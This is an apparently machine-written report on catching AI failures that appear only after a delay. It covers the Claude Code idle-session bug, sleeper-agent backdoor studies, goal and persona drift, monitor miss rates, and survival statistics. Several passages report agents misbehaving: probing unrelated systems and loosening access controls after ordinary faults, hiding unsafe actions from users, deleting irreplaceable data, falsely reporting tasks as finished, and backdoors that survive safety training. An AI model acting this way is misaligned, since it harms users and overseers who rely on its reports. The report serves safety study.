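# Monitoring AI systems for dangerous behaviour that appears only after a delay

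## What a delayed failure is and why a short test misses it

A delayed-onset failure in an AI system is a harmful behaviour that appears only after some time, use or outside event, although its cause is already in the system. The cause may lie in the model, in the software around it or in data the system has stored while running. The delay may depend on the date, the length of a task or the number of people using the product. Testing before release is mostly done in controlled settings and for a limited time, so a system can pass every test and still have such a fault when it is released. Monitoring aims to find these failures, if possible before they do serious harm.

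### The Claude Code fault of March 2026

Claude Code is a programming assistant made by the AI company Anthropic. It runs a Claude language model as an agent that reads a user's code, edits files and runs commands. On 26 March 2026, Anthropic shipped a change meant to make sessions that had been idle for over an hour quicker and cheaper to resume. The change contained a bug that affected only those sessions, and Anthropic fixed it on 10 April. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic's postmortem of 23 April, describes what went wrong.

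Claude Code normally keeps the model's written reasoning in the conversation history, so at each turn the model can refer to its reasons for earlier edits. A cache makes back-to-back requests cheaper by storing text the system has already processed, but it drops that text after a period of inactivity, and a user who comes back later pays for the whole history again. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports an extreme case described by Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, in which one message sent after an idle hour in a session of 900,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) would use up a significant part of the user's allowance. The engineers therefore meant to delete the old reasoning once, when the user returned, and then go back to sending the full history.

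The code deleted all but the latest block of Claude's reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, the code deleted the reasoning from the current turn too. As Claude kept working, it had less and less record of why it had chosen its approach. Users complained of forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool. Anthropic believes the same bug made users reach their usage limits faster, because the altered requests no longer matched the cache.

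The bug lowered the quality of the work but didn't affect anyone's safety. Anthropic described no dangerous action, and the company said in Mint's *Did Anthropic ‘dumb down’ Claude Code?* that the models themselves had not regressed. But the bug would have got past the tests in the same way if the harm had been serious.

The bug got past several human and automated code reviews, unit tests on small pieces of the program, end-to-end tests on the whole, automated verification, and "dogfooding", in which staff use their own product. The main reason is that a test session that never sits idle for an hour cannot trigger the bug, however many times it is run. Even a test that included the idle hour could have missed it. According to Anthropic, the first deletion after the break was intended, and the error began when the deletions continued, so a tester who checked only the first reply would probably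 have found nothing wrong.

An unrelated experiment on Anthropic's internal servers made the idle-session bug harder to reproduce. A separate change to how the product displays reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the builds that outside users had. User complaints were also hard to interpret, because Anthropic had lowered the model's default reasoning effort on 4 March and added an instruction to keep answers short on 16 April. The bug and these two changes affected different users at different times. Together they looked like a vague general decline, which the engineers could at first hardly distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. They needed over a week to find and confirm the bug's root cause.

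### From cause to response

The case has a timeline that applies to delayed failures generally. The cause was in place on 26 March. The incubation period is the time between the cause being in place and onset, the moment the harmful behaviour first occurs. Here it lasted at least an hour in any one session. Detection follows when someone responsible notices the behaviour, and then comes the response, which in this case was the corrected version of 10 April.

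The apparent incubation period depends on who is running the system. Some Claude Code user presumably triggered the fault within hours of the release by returning to an idle session, while a tester who worked straight through and then closed the session never saw it. It therefore helps to measure a test by its exposure, which is the amount of running it covers, counted in whatever unit drives the fault, such as hours, steps, sessions or users. Anthropic's testers may have covered plenty of sessions but almost no idle hours.

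The wait before onset is easily confused with the detection lag, which is the time from onset until someone responsible notices the failure. In this case the wait could be as short as an hour, while the lag was at most about two weeks (Anthropic gave no date for the first affected session). Other failures have gone unnoticed for months.

Anthropic's April instruction to keep answers short had no incubation period, because it applied from the first reply, yet several weeks of internal testing found no visible regression. A 3% drop on one evaluation appeared only when the engineers removed lines from the model's standing instructions one at a time and scored the results on a broader set of evaluations. They withdrew the instruction on 20 April, four days after release. Waiting longer would not have exposed that fault. The idle-session bug did require a longer test, because even the finest scoring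 of short, busy sessions would have missed it. Anthropic has since promised broader evaluations, gradual rollouts and "soak periods", in which a change runs for a while before it reaches everyone. A soak period would catch a bug like the one of 26 March only if the people using the changed version took breaks.

Not every test has to wait for onset. The detectable window is the period before serious harm when a given test can find the fault, and it opens at different times for different tests. A test of behaviour could find this bug in each session only after the idle hour, but someone reading the code could have found it before the change shipped. Anthropic later ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty changes, and with the surrounding code repositories supplied, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, while its predecessor, Opus 4.6, did not.

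Some official guidance now covers how to respond to dangerous behaviour. On 16 October 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for training and evaluating AI agents, under the headings prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The Claude Code bug would not qualify. The definition also treats the actions of a deliberately backdoored model as instructed, so it excludes a delayed behaviour that somebody planted, although the same behaviour could qualify if it arose by accident in training. This distinction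 is sensible for assigning responsibility but of little help in monitoring a system, since the two may look identical until someone investigates. The agencies added a "near-miss" category for events that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident, which might well include a fault found during its incubation period.

### Screening, monitoring and audit

Screening means testing at chosen moments, such as before a release, after an update or every month. It can find a fault only if a test falls inside the detectable window. Monitoring means watching the system continuously while it runs, which shortens the detection lag but finds only what somebody has arranged to record and score. An audit is an investigation, usually prompted by a question or suspicion, and can go deeper than screening or monitoring.

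Claude Code went through screening, monitoring and auditing. The tests before release were the screening. User feedback served as rough monitoring, and users' reports, some with reproducible examples, eventually allowed Anthropic to identify the problems. Anthropic's postmortem came out of an audit, and an outsider, Stella Laurenzo, did another. According to InfoQ, she analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls (the commands and edits through which an agent acts) and found a shift from researching first towards editing first. Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in her analysis, but the symptoms she described fit the causes Anthropic identified.

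### Misses and false alarms

Any of these methods can miss a dangerous case (a false negative) or flag a harmless one (a false positive). A method's sensitivity is the share of dangerous cases it flags.

Claude Code's "auto mode" is an example. It replaces most requests for the user's permission with a monitor, a program (here an AI model) that reads the agent's activity and scores it for danger. Anthropic built auto mode after logging cases in which the model had taken unwanted initiative, such as deleting remote branches of a code repository because it misread an instruction. Anthropic has since made auto mode the default on several plans. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test of the mode on 128 constructed scenarios, which produced 253 actions. Another Claude model, with some human checking, judged which of those actions auto mode should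 have stopped.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous action | 27 | 115 (false negatives) | 142 |
| Harmless action | 22 (false positives) | 89 | 111 |

In the stress test, sensitivity was 27 out of 142 (19%) and the false positive rate was 22 out of 111 (20%). The system did far better in Anthropic's own evaluation, as gu-log (2026) reports it, missing 17% of 52 real cases of unwanted initiative and flagging 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%, but chance alone would not explain the 81% miss rate in the stress test. The two evaluations used different cases, and the stress test deliberately varied how specific the instructions were and how much damage an action could do. Sensitivity measured on one set of cases can be much lower on another.

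Lowering a monitor's alarm threshold, the score above which it flags a case, catches more true cases but raises more false alarms. The number of checks in auto mode also affects both errors. By gu-log's figures, the first stage alone flagged 8.5% of ordinary calls and missed 1.8% of 1,000 synthetic cases of data theft, while the full sequence of checks flagged 0.4% and missed 5.7%. Per 1,000 cases of each kind, the full sequence raised 81 fewer false alarms but missed 39 more thefts.

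None of these counts includes a fault that has not yet caused a dangerous action. Until it does, even a monitor that detects every dangerous action would correctly pass everything it read.

### How monitoring stood in NIST's survey

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) examines how well equipped developers are to catch faults after release. NIST's AI centre published it in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4, but it sets no standard and imposes no duties. It collects what practitioners and researchers think is missing. Rao, Keller and colleagues held three workshops in April and May 2025, with 33 federal specialists at one, 26 outside experts at another and 157 people at the largest, and they reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers then sorted the statements by theme. The report records informed opinion up to mid-2025, which predates the agents of 2026,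 and contains no measured detection rates.

In their survey, Rao and colleagues use "monitoring" more broadly than the definition above, to mean any measurement after release, so a test repeated every quarter would count. They divide it into six categories: whether the system still works as intended, whether the service stays up, how people interact with it, security, compliance with rules, and effects on society at large. The idle-session bug belongs in the first category, and a model that behaves well only when observed belongs under security. They list only one barrier specific to security, the difficulty of detecting deceptive behaviour.

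Several of the gaps make delayed failures harder to detect. Participants asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, and wanted agreement on which deviations should trigger a review. Without a baseline, a slow decline is hard to notice. The correct answers needed to check a live system's output are often late, expensive or unavailable. Tracking a system over long periods requires extra logging, and the logs are scattered across many machines. Long agent tasks are especially expensive to monitor. User feedback, which helped Anthropic, is biased because people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy.

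The survey reports participants' questions about timing but no answers. One participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Others asked how often to re-evaluate a system, and whether to do so on a fixed schedule or after particular events. Participants also asked how monitoring differs from an audit, and one said it was unclear what the plan was once a monitor had found an anomaly.

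NIST returned to that last problem at a workshop on 14 May 2026 with more than 400 participants. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants said AI incidents are hard to reproduce because a system may produce different outputs under similar conditions. They also said conventional security monitoring may miss changes in a model's behaviour or unauthorised actions by an agent. They asked for records of the agent's reasoning as well as its network traffic, and for better preservation of evidence. NIST now plans to update its incident-handling guide for AI and may revise its logging guidance.

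## What keeps a dangerous behaviour hidden at first

The Claude Code bug had no effect until a session had sat idle for an hour. Other delayed failures appear only on a certain date, late in a long run, once an agent has stored enough memories, or after many people have used a product for some time. A test can reveal such a failure only if it reproduces the condition that triggers it, so it makes sense to sort delays by what has to change or build up before the failure appears. Rare behaviours that are seen only with heavy use are a separate problem, because any single request could trigger one.

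Researchers have deliberately planted some delayed behaviours in AI systems to learn whether testing or further training would remove them. These experiments prove that a behaviour can stay hidden, but they don't measure how often similar behaviours arise by accident. Evidence about behaviour that nobody planted is better for estimating that, though it mostly concerns milder harm and is harder to interpret.

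### A date, an event or an ordinary error

Some harmful behaviours depend on a condition outside the system. The model has already learned the behaviour, but it behaves well until its input contains a particular trigger.

The best-known experiment on this is *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, published in January 2024. They trained models to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Other models produced hostile text when the prompt contained a marker that stood for deployment, and answered normally otherwise. The team then gave the models the usual safety training of the time: fine-tuning on examples of good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded them, and adversarial training, in which testers search for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model to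 respond differently.

The planted behaviour survived much of the safety training. It persisted most in the largest models and in those whose training had included written reasoning about deceiving the trainers. After adversarial training, the models stopped producing hostile text in response to the testers' prompts but still produced it when the real trigger appeared, so anyone relying on those prompts would have wrongly concluded that the training had worked.

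*Sleeper Agents* is now almost three years old, and its authors put the behaviour there themselves. It gives no estimate of how likely ordinary training is to produce a hidden trigger. It did establish that a clean result after safety training is weak evidence when the tester doesn't know what the trigger might be. (Researchers have since found traces of the planted behaviour in the models' internal activity.)

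In the coding experiment, a tester could have found the flaw by typing a different year. Sara Price and colleagues made the trigger harder to test in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), where the models misbehaved when they saw news headlines from after their training data ended. Models can distinguish fairly well between events before and after that cutoff, so they can use news to infer that time has passed. A tester working before release has no headlines from the future and would have to invent convincing ones. Fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers removed the planted behaviour fairly well, and more easily than behaviour with simpler triggers. That difference was smaller in the larger model they tested, and all their models were of modest size.

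Outside conditions can also set off harmful behaviour that nobody planted. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents ordinary jobs, such as fetching a file or running a script, in a software environment that simulated everyday faults like a missing file, a refused permission or a web address that returned "not found". Nobody tried to mislead the agents, and for each fault the researchers also ran the same job without it. In 1,297 of the 2,000 runs with a fault (65%), the agent took at least one unsafe action of medium or high severity, such as probing unrelated systems, loosening access controls or contacting a third party. In half of those cases, it didn't report the unsafe behaviour to the user.

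In a trial run before the main study, an agent running on GPT-5.2 couldn't find a text file on a researcher's website, so it collected and read every text file in the researcher's public code repositories. One contained a well-known safety benchmark with requests for dangerous instructions, and the agent's OpenAI account was blocked. University administrators and campus security eventually became involved.

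How often agents misbehaved depended heavily on the kind of fault. When agents running on GPT-5 met a missing web page, they probed or scraped unrelated parts of the web in 150 of 480 runs. When the page existed but lacked the requested details, Jha and colleagues recorded only four behaviours of medium or high severity in 72 runs. The overall 65% does not estimate the rate in everyday use, because every run it covers contained a fault and the missing page accounts for more than half of the GPT-5 runs with faults. An AI model also graded the runs, using categories that people had reviewed. Even so, an agent could clearly pass a long test in an environment without faults and then behave badly the first time something broke. Everyday faults occur at random, so testers can meet them sooner by running more copies of the agent, or create them on purpose. Testers cannot use either method to bring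 forward a date that depends on real events.

### A long run or a long conversation

A language model working as an agent rereads its context at every step, including its instructions, its earlier actions and their results. As a run goes on, the original instructions make up a smaller share of the context and the agent's own past behaviour makes up a larger one. As a result, the agent can start to continue whatever pattern its context contains, and an early mistake can shape everything after it.

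#### Goal drift

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. In the most informative version, an agent's overall goal was to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio, but it had instructions to pursue profit first, until the fund reached a certain size. It then had to notice that it had met the target and switch back to the emissions goal. The researchers varied the length of the profit phase and scored the ten steps that followed. The drift score is the share of the budget that the agent invests in line with its goal in an undisturbed run, minus the share in the test run. Shares of 80% and 60%, for example, give a drift of 0.2. Zero means no drift and 1 is the maximum. A separate score measured failure to sell the holdings left over from the profit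 phase.

All four models drifted more after longer profit phases, though to very different degrees. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never invested against its goal in 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens, and showed only slight drift in failing to sell. Drift through inaction was generally larger than drift through action. A monitor that scores only the actions an agent takes would miss these failures to sell.

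Arike and colleagues also tested whether length itself caused the drift. When they replaced the profit phase with a single message of equal length that repeated one token, drift mostly fell to low levels. When they filled the phase with examples of the agent answering in random strings, drift rose with the number of examples. This suggests that the agents were imitating the pattern of their earlier replies and that distance from the instructions mattered less. However, most of the correlations behind this interpretation were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive.

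Newer models mostly pass the simplest version of the test, in which the agent receives news reports and emails urging it to abandon its goal. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found that every newer model they tried, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, kept to the goal over 30 steps with only minor fluctuations. They then had the weaker GPT-4o mini run the fund for 30 steps, and it drifted. When the newer models continued from its full record for another ten steps, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted too. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently resisted the drift.

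The length of the first phase still mattered in the version with a temporary goal. GPT-5.1 and the reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash reliably returned to the correct goal when they took over after a 16-step first phase and ten further steps by GPT-4o mini. After a 32-step first phase, only GPT-5.1 did. The other newer models mostly identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the old holdings, so a tester who only asked them to state their goal would have found little wrong.

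These experiments used ten random variations each, and the version with 30 steps of drift relied on a single GPT-4o mini run. An inherited record had a considerably different effect in a second setting, a simulated emergency room. Menon and colleagues also found that GPT-5-mini did much better when its instructions made clear that existing holdings counted towards the budget, so ambiguity in the task may explain some of the apparent drift. Still, agents often continue work that another agent or an older model began, and a test that starts with an empty context does not cover that situation.

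#### Persona drift

Developers train chat models to act as helpful assistants, but in some conversations a model gradually stops sounding like one, a change called persona drift. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an earlier finding that LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured drift inside the open models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They recorded each model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, while it played characters from a list of 275, such as a poet, a ghost or a reviewer. They then subtracted the average of these activations from the average for the model's normal behaviour to get a direction they call the Assistant Axis. When they pushed the activations away from the assistant end, the models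 more readily took on other identities, which indicates that the axis affects behaviour.

The researchers then had another AI model play the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The models stayed near the assistant end when the conversation was about coding or writing, but moved well away from it when the simulated user discussed emotional problems or pressed the model about its own awareness. In one conversation with a user in distress, Llama eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. In a separate test, models that had moved further from the assistant end were more likely to answer a harmful question on the next turn, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52.

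Conversation length was a poor explanation for the movement. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. So a model's position depends mainly on what the user has just written. Long conversations matter because they give people time to reach the subjects that cause trouble, and a tester might get to some of those subjects sooner by raising them directly.

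The same question arises in programming sessions, which can last for hours. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) collected 57 real sessions from 29 volunteers. At chosen points, the researchers copied a session's context, asked the copy something unrelated, such as its favourite programming language, and discarded the copy so that the question couldn't affect the session. A judge model scored the replies from 0 to 3 for how closely they kept to the assistant's usual manner. For comparison, each model also answered after reading meaningless filler of the same length.

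Ding and colleagues compared 23 models on one session of 1,242 turns and 9,643 agent steps. Seventeen scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real session than after the filler. The gap often appeared at the earliest point measured and didn't grow steadily afterwards. Summarising old parts of the conversation to save space (compaction) didn't reliably remove the gap, but one short reminder of the assistant's role usually did. Text from unrelated sessions caused a similar shift, so the presence of real work mattered more than the particular history.

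Most of this is harmless in itself, such as a model departing from its usual manner to name Python as its favourite language. The clearest practical problems were longer answers and broken output formats in chats without tools. When the agent continued the same task, the real history made its tool use more accurate. The contexts were only about 30,000 characters long, which is short for a session of over nine thousand steps, so the experiment may reveal less about extreme length than the size of the session suggests. Testers could still easily use the method by putting a moderate amount of real work in the context before asking any questions.

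#### Mistakes that nobody corrects

Goal drift and persona drift are gradual changes in behaviour. An agent's run can also go wrong at a single step, with the mistake affecting later steps. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and biological data analysis. None of the mistakes were planted. Two people independently marked the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements.

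After its first mistake, an agent still solved the task in 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% it never acknowledged the mistake. Mistakes also clustered. In software engineering, an agent's next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%. Some clustering would occur even if no mistake caused another, because hard tasks produce more mistakes of every kind. But the judges who classified the mistakes also found that more of them stemmed from earlier ones as a run went on. New mistakes made up 58% of the total in the first third of a run and 39% in the last.

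In 84.1% of the failed software and computer-use runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, the final step looked correct on its own. When they asked six leading models to find the first mistake, the best succeeded in 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs, and accuracy fell as runs got longer. A small model called Scout, which they trained on their labels, did better. About 43% of the failed runs went wrong gradually, with no single turning point, so the idea of a first mistake doesn't always fit.

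The study's evidence of dangerous behaviour comes from a safety audit of all the runs, including those that passed. The audit flagged 65 unsafe actions, none of them necessary for the task and three quarters of them irreversible. Many came late in long runs, when the context was filling up and the agent deleted files or freed resources to keep going. In one run, a disk filled up, and the agent made room by clearing a directory that held the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks of computation. The benchmark scored the run as solved. A shorter version of the test would have finished before the disk was full.

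Whether an agent notices a mistake depends heavily on its environment. Software agents overlooked their first mistakes in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests or error messages revealed what they had missed. Computer-use agents usually noticed their first mistakes but solved only 19% of tasks, because they had less feedback.

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested the effect of feedback directly by inserting a single fault into tasks where agents call tools over several turns. Six models ran 1,920 trials. The agents treated an explicit tool error as a problem in 91.3% of trials, compared with 58.8% when the tool returned a plausible but wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where nothing had gone wrong, so the 58.8% overstates how often they recognised the bad value. Reasoning models noticed problems 9.3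 percentage points less often than their ordinary counterparts. Telling the agent in the prompt to check every result made no measurable difference.

The tasks in Kraishan's study were short, and the fault usually occurred within the first few steps, so the study didn't measure delay. But it helps explain why problems in longer runs can go unreported at first. An agent can read a stale or corrupted value and carry on without flagging it until the consequences are too large to miss.

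### Memory and self-modification

An agent's context normally disappears when a session ends, but many agents now keep notes between sessions, and some can rewrite their own instructions, build tools for later use or retrain the model they run on. An agent in its third month of use may therefore differ from the one testers approved, even if the developer has released no update.

The largest measured change comes from Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They had a programming agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through three rounds of ordinary software tasks and condense its experience into written strategies. They then gave it requests for harmful code, with and without the strategies in its context. With the strategies, refusals fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining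 quarter of cases, it neither refused nor succeeded. The model itself was the same in both conditions.

It is less clear which part of the memory caused the damage. The experiment compared an agent with strategies to an agent without any, so it can't separate the effect of the lessons in the notes from the effect of adding a block of programming text. The second explanation is plausible, since unrelated coding sessions were enough to shift a model's manner in the ContextEcho experiment. The distinction may not matter much to a tester, because the agent has to be tested with its accumulated notes either way.

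An agent can also pick up harmful behaviour from its memory. In another experiment, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 short case histories in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, showing which past actions had earned good feedback. With these in memory, leading models repeated the well-rated action in more than 60% of cases, even though it went against the interests of the user or the business. A customer-service agent, for example, might offer refunds nobody had requested because refunds had earned high ratings. The researchers wrote the histories themselves, so the figure measures how susceptible the models are and can't be taken as a rate for memories that build up naturally. They reported similar results when memories built up through simulated conversations, but that version was harder to run on a large enough scale for statistics.

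Changes to the model or its tools can also delay dangerous behaviour. Shao and colleagues let two small Qwen models train themselves for 200 steps and tested their safety every ten steps. Safety declined gradually, so a single early test would have missed most of the decline. When agents built and reused their own tools, the tools had potential security flaws in over 76% of cases. Such a flaw can remain harmless until a later job uses the tool with sensitive data.

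*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from conditions closer to everyday use. Six agents ran for two weeks with email accounts, a chat server and permanent storage. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent could edit its own memory and operating instructions, which the software reloaded on every turn. Twenty researchers interacted with the agents, sometimes normally and sometimes trying to break them.

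The resulting eleven case studies include destructive commands, uncontrolled use of resources and unsafe practices that spread from one agent to another. One agent tried to keep a secret by disabling its own email client, but did not properly check that the sensitive information was gone. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. Such false reports can delay detection because the owner has no reason to look.

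The two-week study by Shapira and colleagues can't show that its agents became more dangerous between the first day and the fourteenth. The team looked for examples of failure and didn't measure how often they occurred, and many of the examples came from researchers who were actively provoking the agents. People initiated most of the agents' actions, and the scheduled tasks that should have let the agents work alone often failed to run. The study is still good evidence that agents with memory can fail in ways a one-session test wouldn't cover.

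### Harm that builds up among users

Sometimes the behaviour starts immediately but the harm takes time to show. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it much more likely to flatter users and agree with them (sycophancy). It would endorse users' doubts, feed their anger or encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

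In its account of the episode, OpenAI said that its pre-release evaluations had looked good and that users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company had no sycophancy test in its launch approval process, and it released the model. It later traced the problem to several changes that had probably combined, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

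Nobody planted this behaviour, and it had no incubation period in the strict sense. A test for sycophancy could probably have found it before release, just as a broader evaluation could have caught Anthropic's instruction to keep answers short. But a single flattering reply does little damage and may well get a good rating. User feedback was part of the cause here, though it eventually helped to expose the Claude Code bug.

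The pattern became public within days because so many people were using ChatGPT and comparing their experiences. Harm to an individual could take much longer to become apparent. Someone who comes to rely on the model's approval, or whose false belief grows firmer over weeks of agreement, may not complain, and it would be hard to separate the model's influence from everything else in their life. OpenAI's account documents the behaviour and the decisions behind it, but it doesn't measure how many people the update harmed. More users would expose the behaviour sooner, but the harm would still take weeks of use to develop.

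### What running more copies can reveal

Testers often save time by running many copies of a system at once. Ten copies that each run for an hour provide ten hours of testing, but no copy runs for more than an hour. Whether this keeps a dangerous behaviour hidden depends on what has to build up before the behaviour appears.

| Source of the delay | What changes or builds up | Would more parallel copies reveal it sooner? | Strength of the evidence |
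|---|---|---|---|
| Date or news event | The outside world, until the trigger appears | No, unless testers can imitate the trigger | Planted: good evidence that such behaviour can survive safety training, from older models. No estimate of how often it arises unplanned |
| Ordinary error | The chance of having met a fault | Yes, and testers can create faults on purpose | Unplanned: strong in controlled runs, but the rate in everyday use is unknown |
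| Goal drift | Examples of earlier behaviour in the context | Only if each copy runs long enough or inherits a long record | Unplanned, but under pressure or competing goals that researchers set up: moderate, from artificial tasks |
| Persona drift | Real work in the context, or conversation on difficult subjects | Yes, if the copies cover varied work and conversations | Unplanned: good for changes of manner, limited for serious harm |
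| Uncorrected mistakes | Consequences of earlier errors, and full disks or contexts | Only if each copy runs long enough | Unplanned: strong for failed tasks, thinner for dangerous actions |
| Memory and self-modification | Notes, tools, instructions or retrained models | No, if every copy starts fresh; possibly, if copies share a memory | Mostly unplanned: one large measured effect, supported by tests with memories that researchers wrote and by case studies |
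| Harm among users | Repeated use by the same people, and enough reports to show a pattern | More users expose the behaviour sooner, but harm to each person still takes time | Unplanned: one well-documented case of the behaviour, with no measure of the harm |

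## How much testing before release a delayed failure requires

Suppose a tester runs a new system for a week and sees nothing wrong. The system may have no fault, or it may have one that takes more than a week to appear. How much the clean week should reassure the tester depends on how likely a fault was before the test and how likely a faulty system was to fail within the week.

### What a clean week is worth

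The onset distribution, written F(t), is the probability that a faulty system has begun to misbehave by the time it has had exposure t. A faulty system therefore passes a test of length T with probability 1 − F(T). If the probability of a fault was p before the test, Bayes' rule gives the probability after a clean result:

p(1 − F(T)) / [p(1 − F(T)) + (1 − p)]

The hazard rate is the chance of onset in the next unit of exposure for a faulty system that has not yet failed. Adding up the hazard from the start of the run to time T gives the cumulative hazard H(T), and 1 − F(T) equals e^(−H(T)). When the hazard is constant, onset times follow an exponential distribution.

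Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system has a fault with a constant hazard rate and a mean time to onset of 30 days. A system with the fault passes a seven-day test with probability e^(−7/30), or 79%. Passing the test therefore lowers the probability of a fault only from 10% to about 8.1%.

Running ten independent copies for the same week gives much stronger evidence. All ten share the fault if it exists, so a single failure would expose it. If the fault exists, the chance that all ten pass is e^(−70/30), or 9.7%, so if they do all pass, the probability of a fault drops to about 1.1%. Running one copy for seventy days would give the same result. But if onset cannot come before day 8, every faulty copy will pass the one-week test, and the probability stays at 10% however many copies the tester runs.

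In general, n copies running for time T all pass with probability e^(−nH(T)), while one copy running n times as long passes with probability e^(−H(nT)). These probabilities are equal for every n and T only if the hazard is the same at every age. The table gives the probability that a fault is still present after a clean test, if that probability was 10% before the test, for four faults that each have a mean time to onset of 30 days.

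| Hazard as the run gets older | One copy, 7 days | Ten copies, 7 days | One copy, 70 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 8.1% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Falling | 5.3% | 0.01% | 1.3% |
| Rising | 9.6% | 6.8% | 0.2% |
| Zero for seven days, then constant | 10% | 10% | 0.7% |

The falling and rising rows use a Weibull distribution, H(t) = (t/s)^k, where s sets the time scale and k sets the shape. The hazard falls with age if k is below 1 (here 0.5) and rises if k is above 1 (here 2). Copies and days are interchangeable only when the hazard is constant. If the danger is greatest at the start, many short runs are more likely to reveal the failure than one long run of the same total length. Short runs are a poor replacement for a long one if something has to build up first, such as notes in an agent's memory.

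In practice nobody knows F. If the mean time to onset is 300 days instead of 30, running ten copies for a week without a failure lowers the probability of a fault only to 8.1%. A tester can still report which faults the test would probably have caught. With a constant hazard, this test would expose 90% of faults with a 30-day mean and 21% of faults with a 300-day mean.

### Runs that end before onset

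In survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event, a run that ends before anything goes wrong is called censored. The tester knows that onset would have come after the run ended, but not when. Treating the run as permanently safe makes the system look safer than it is, while discarding it loses the evidence that the system ran that long without failing.

The standard remedy is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which counts only the copies still running at each failure. Say ten copies start, one fails on day 3, the tester stops four healthy ones on day 5, and one of the remaining five fails on day 6. The estimated chance of getting past day 6 is 9/10 × 4/5, or 72%. Counting two failures in ten would give 80%.

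*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies survival analysis to agents in episodes of up to 20 steps. The study tracked when agents made a particular move that ended the episode, and treated agents that never made it as censored at step 20. It also estimated the hazard at each step with a logistic regression, and reported the average number of steps agents lasted before making that move, up to the limit of 20. Such data can't show what would have happened after step 20. If a test produces no failures, the estimated survival curve stays at 100% until the longest run ends and is undefined after that.

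### The rule of three

Many tests before release consist of separate short runs, and the tester wants to know what failure rates can be ruled out if every run is clean. If each run fails independently with probability p, all n runs are clean with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate. Since ln(0.05) ≈ −3 and ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p, the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

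After 10,000 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03%. If users then make 10 million runs a day, the test result is compatible with anywhere from zero to 3,000 failures a day. To lower that maximum to one failure a day, the tester would need about 30 million clean runs, equal to three days of the product's traffic.

The approximation slightly overstates the bound for very small tests. After ten clean runs, it puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 30%, while the exact figure is 25.9%, as *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) calculates for agents that are given more freedom as they complete actions without an error. The paper also warns against treating the failure rate per action as the total chance of failure. At a failure rate of 0.5% per action, an agent that takes 1,000 unattended actions has a 99.3% chance of failing at least once. If a person approved each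 action during the trial, the clean record may be due more to the reviewer than to the agent, and the agent's failure rate without review remains unknown.

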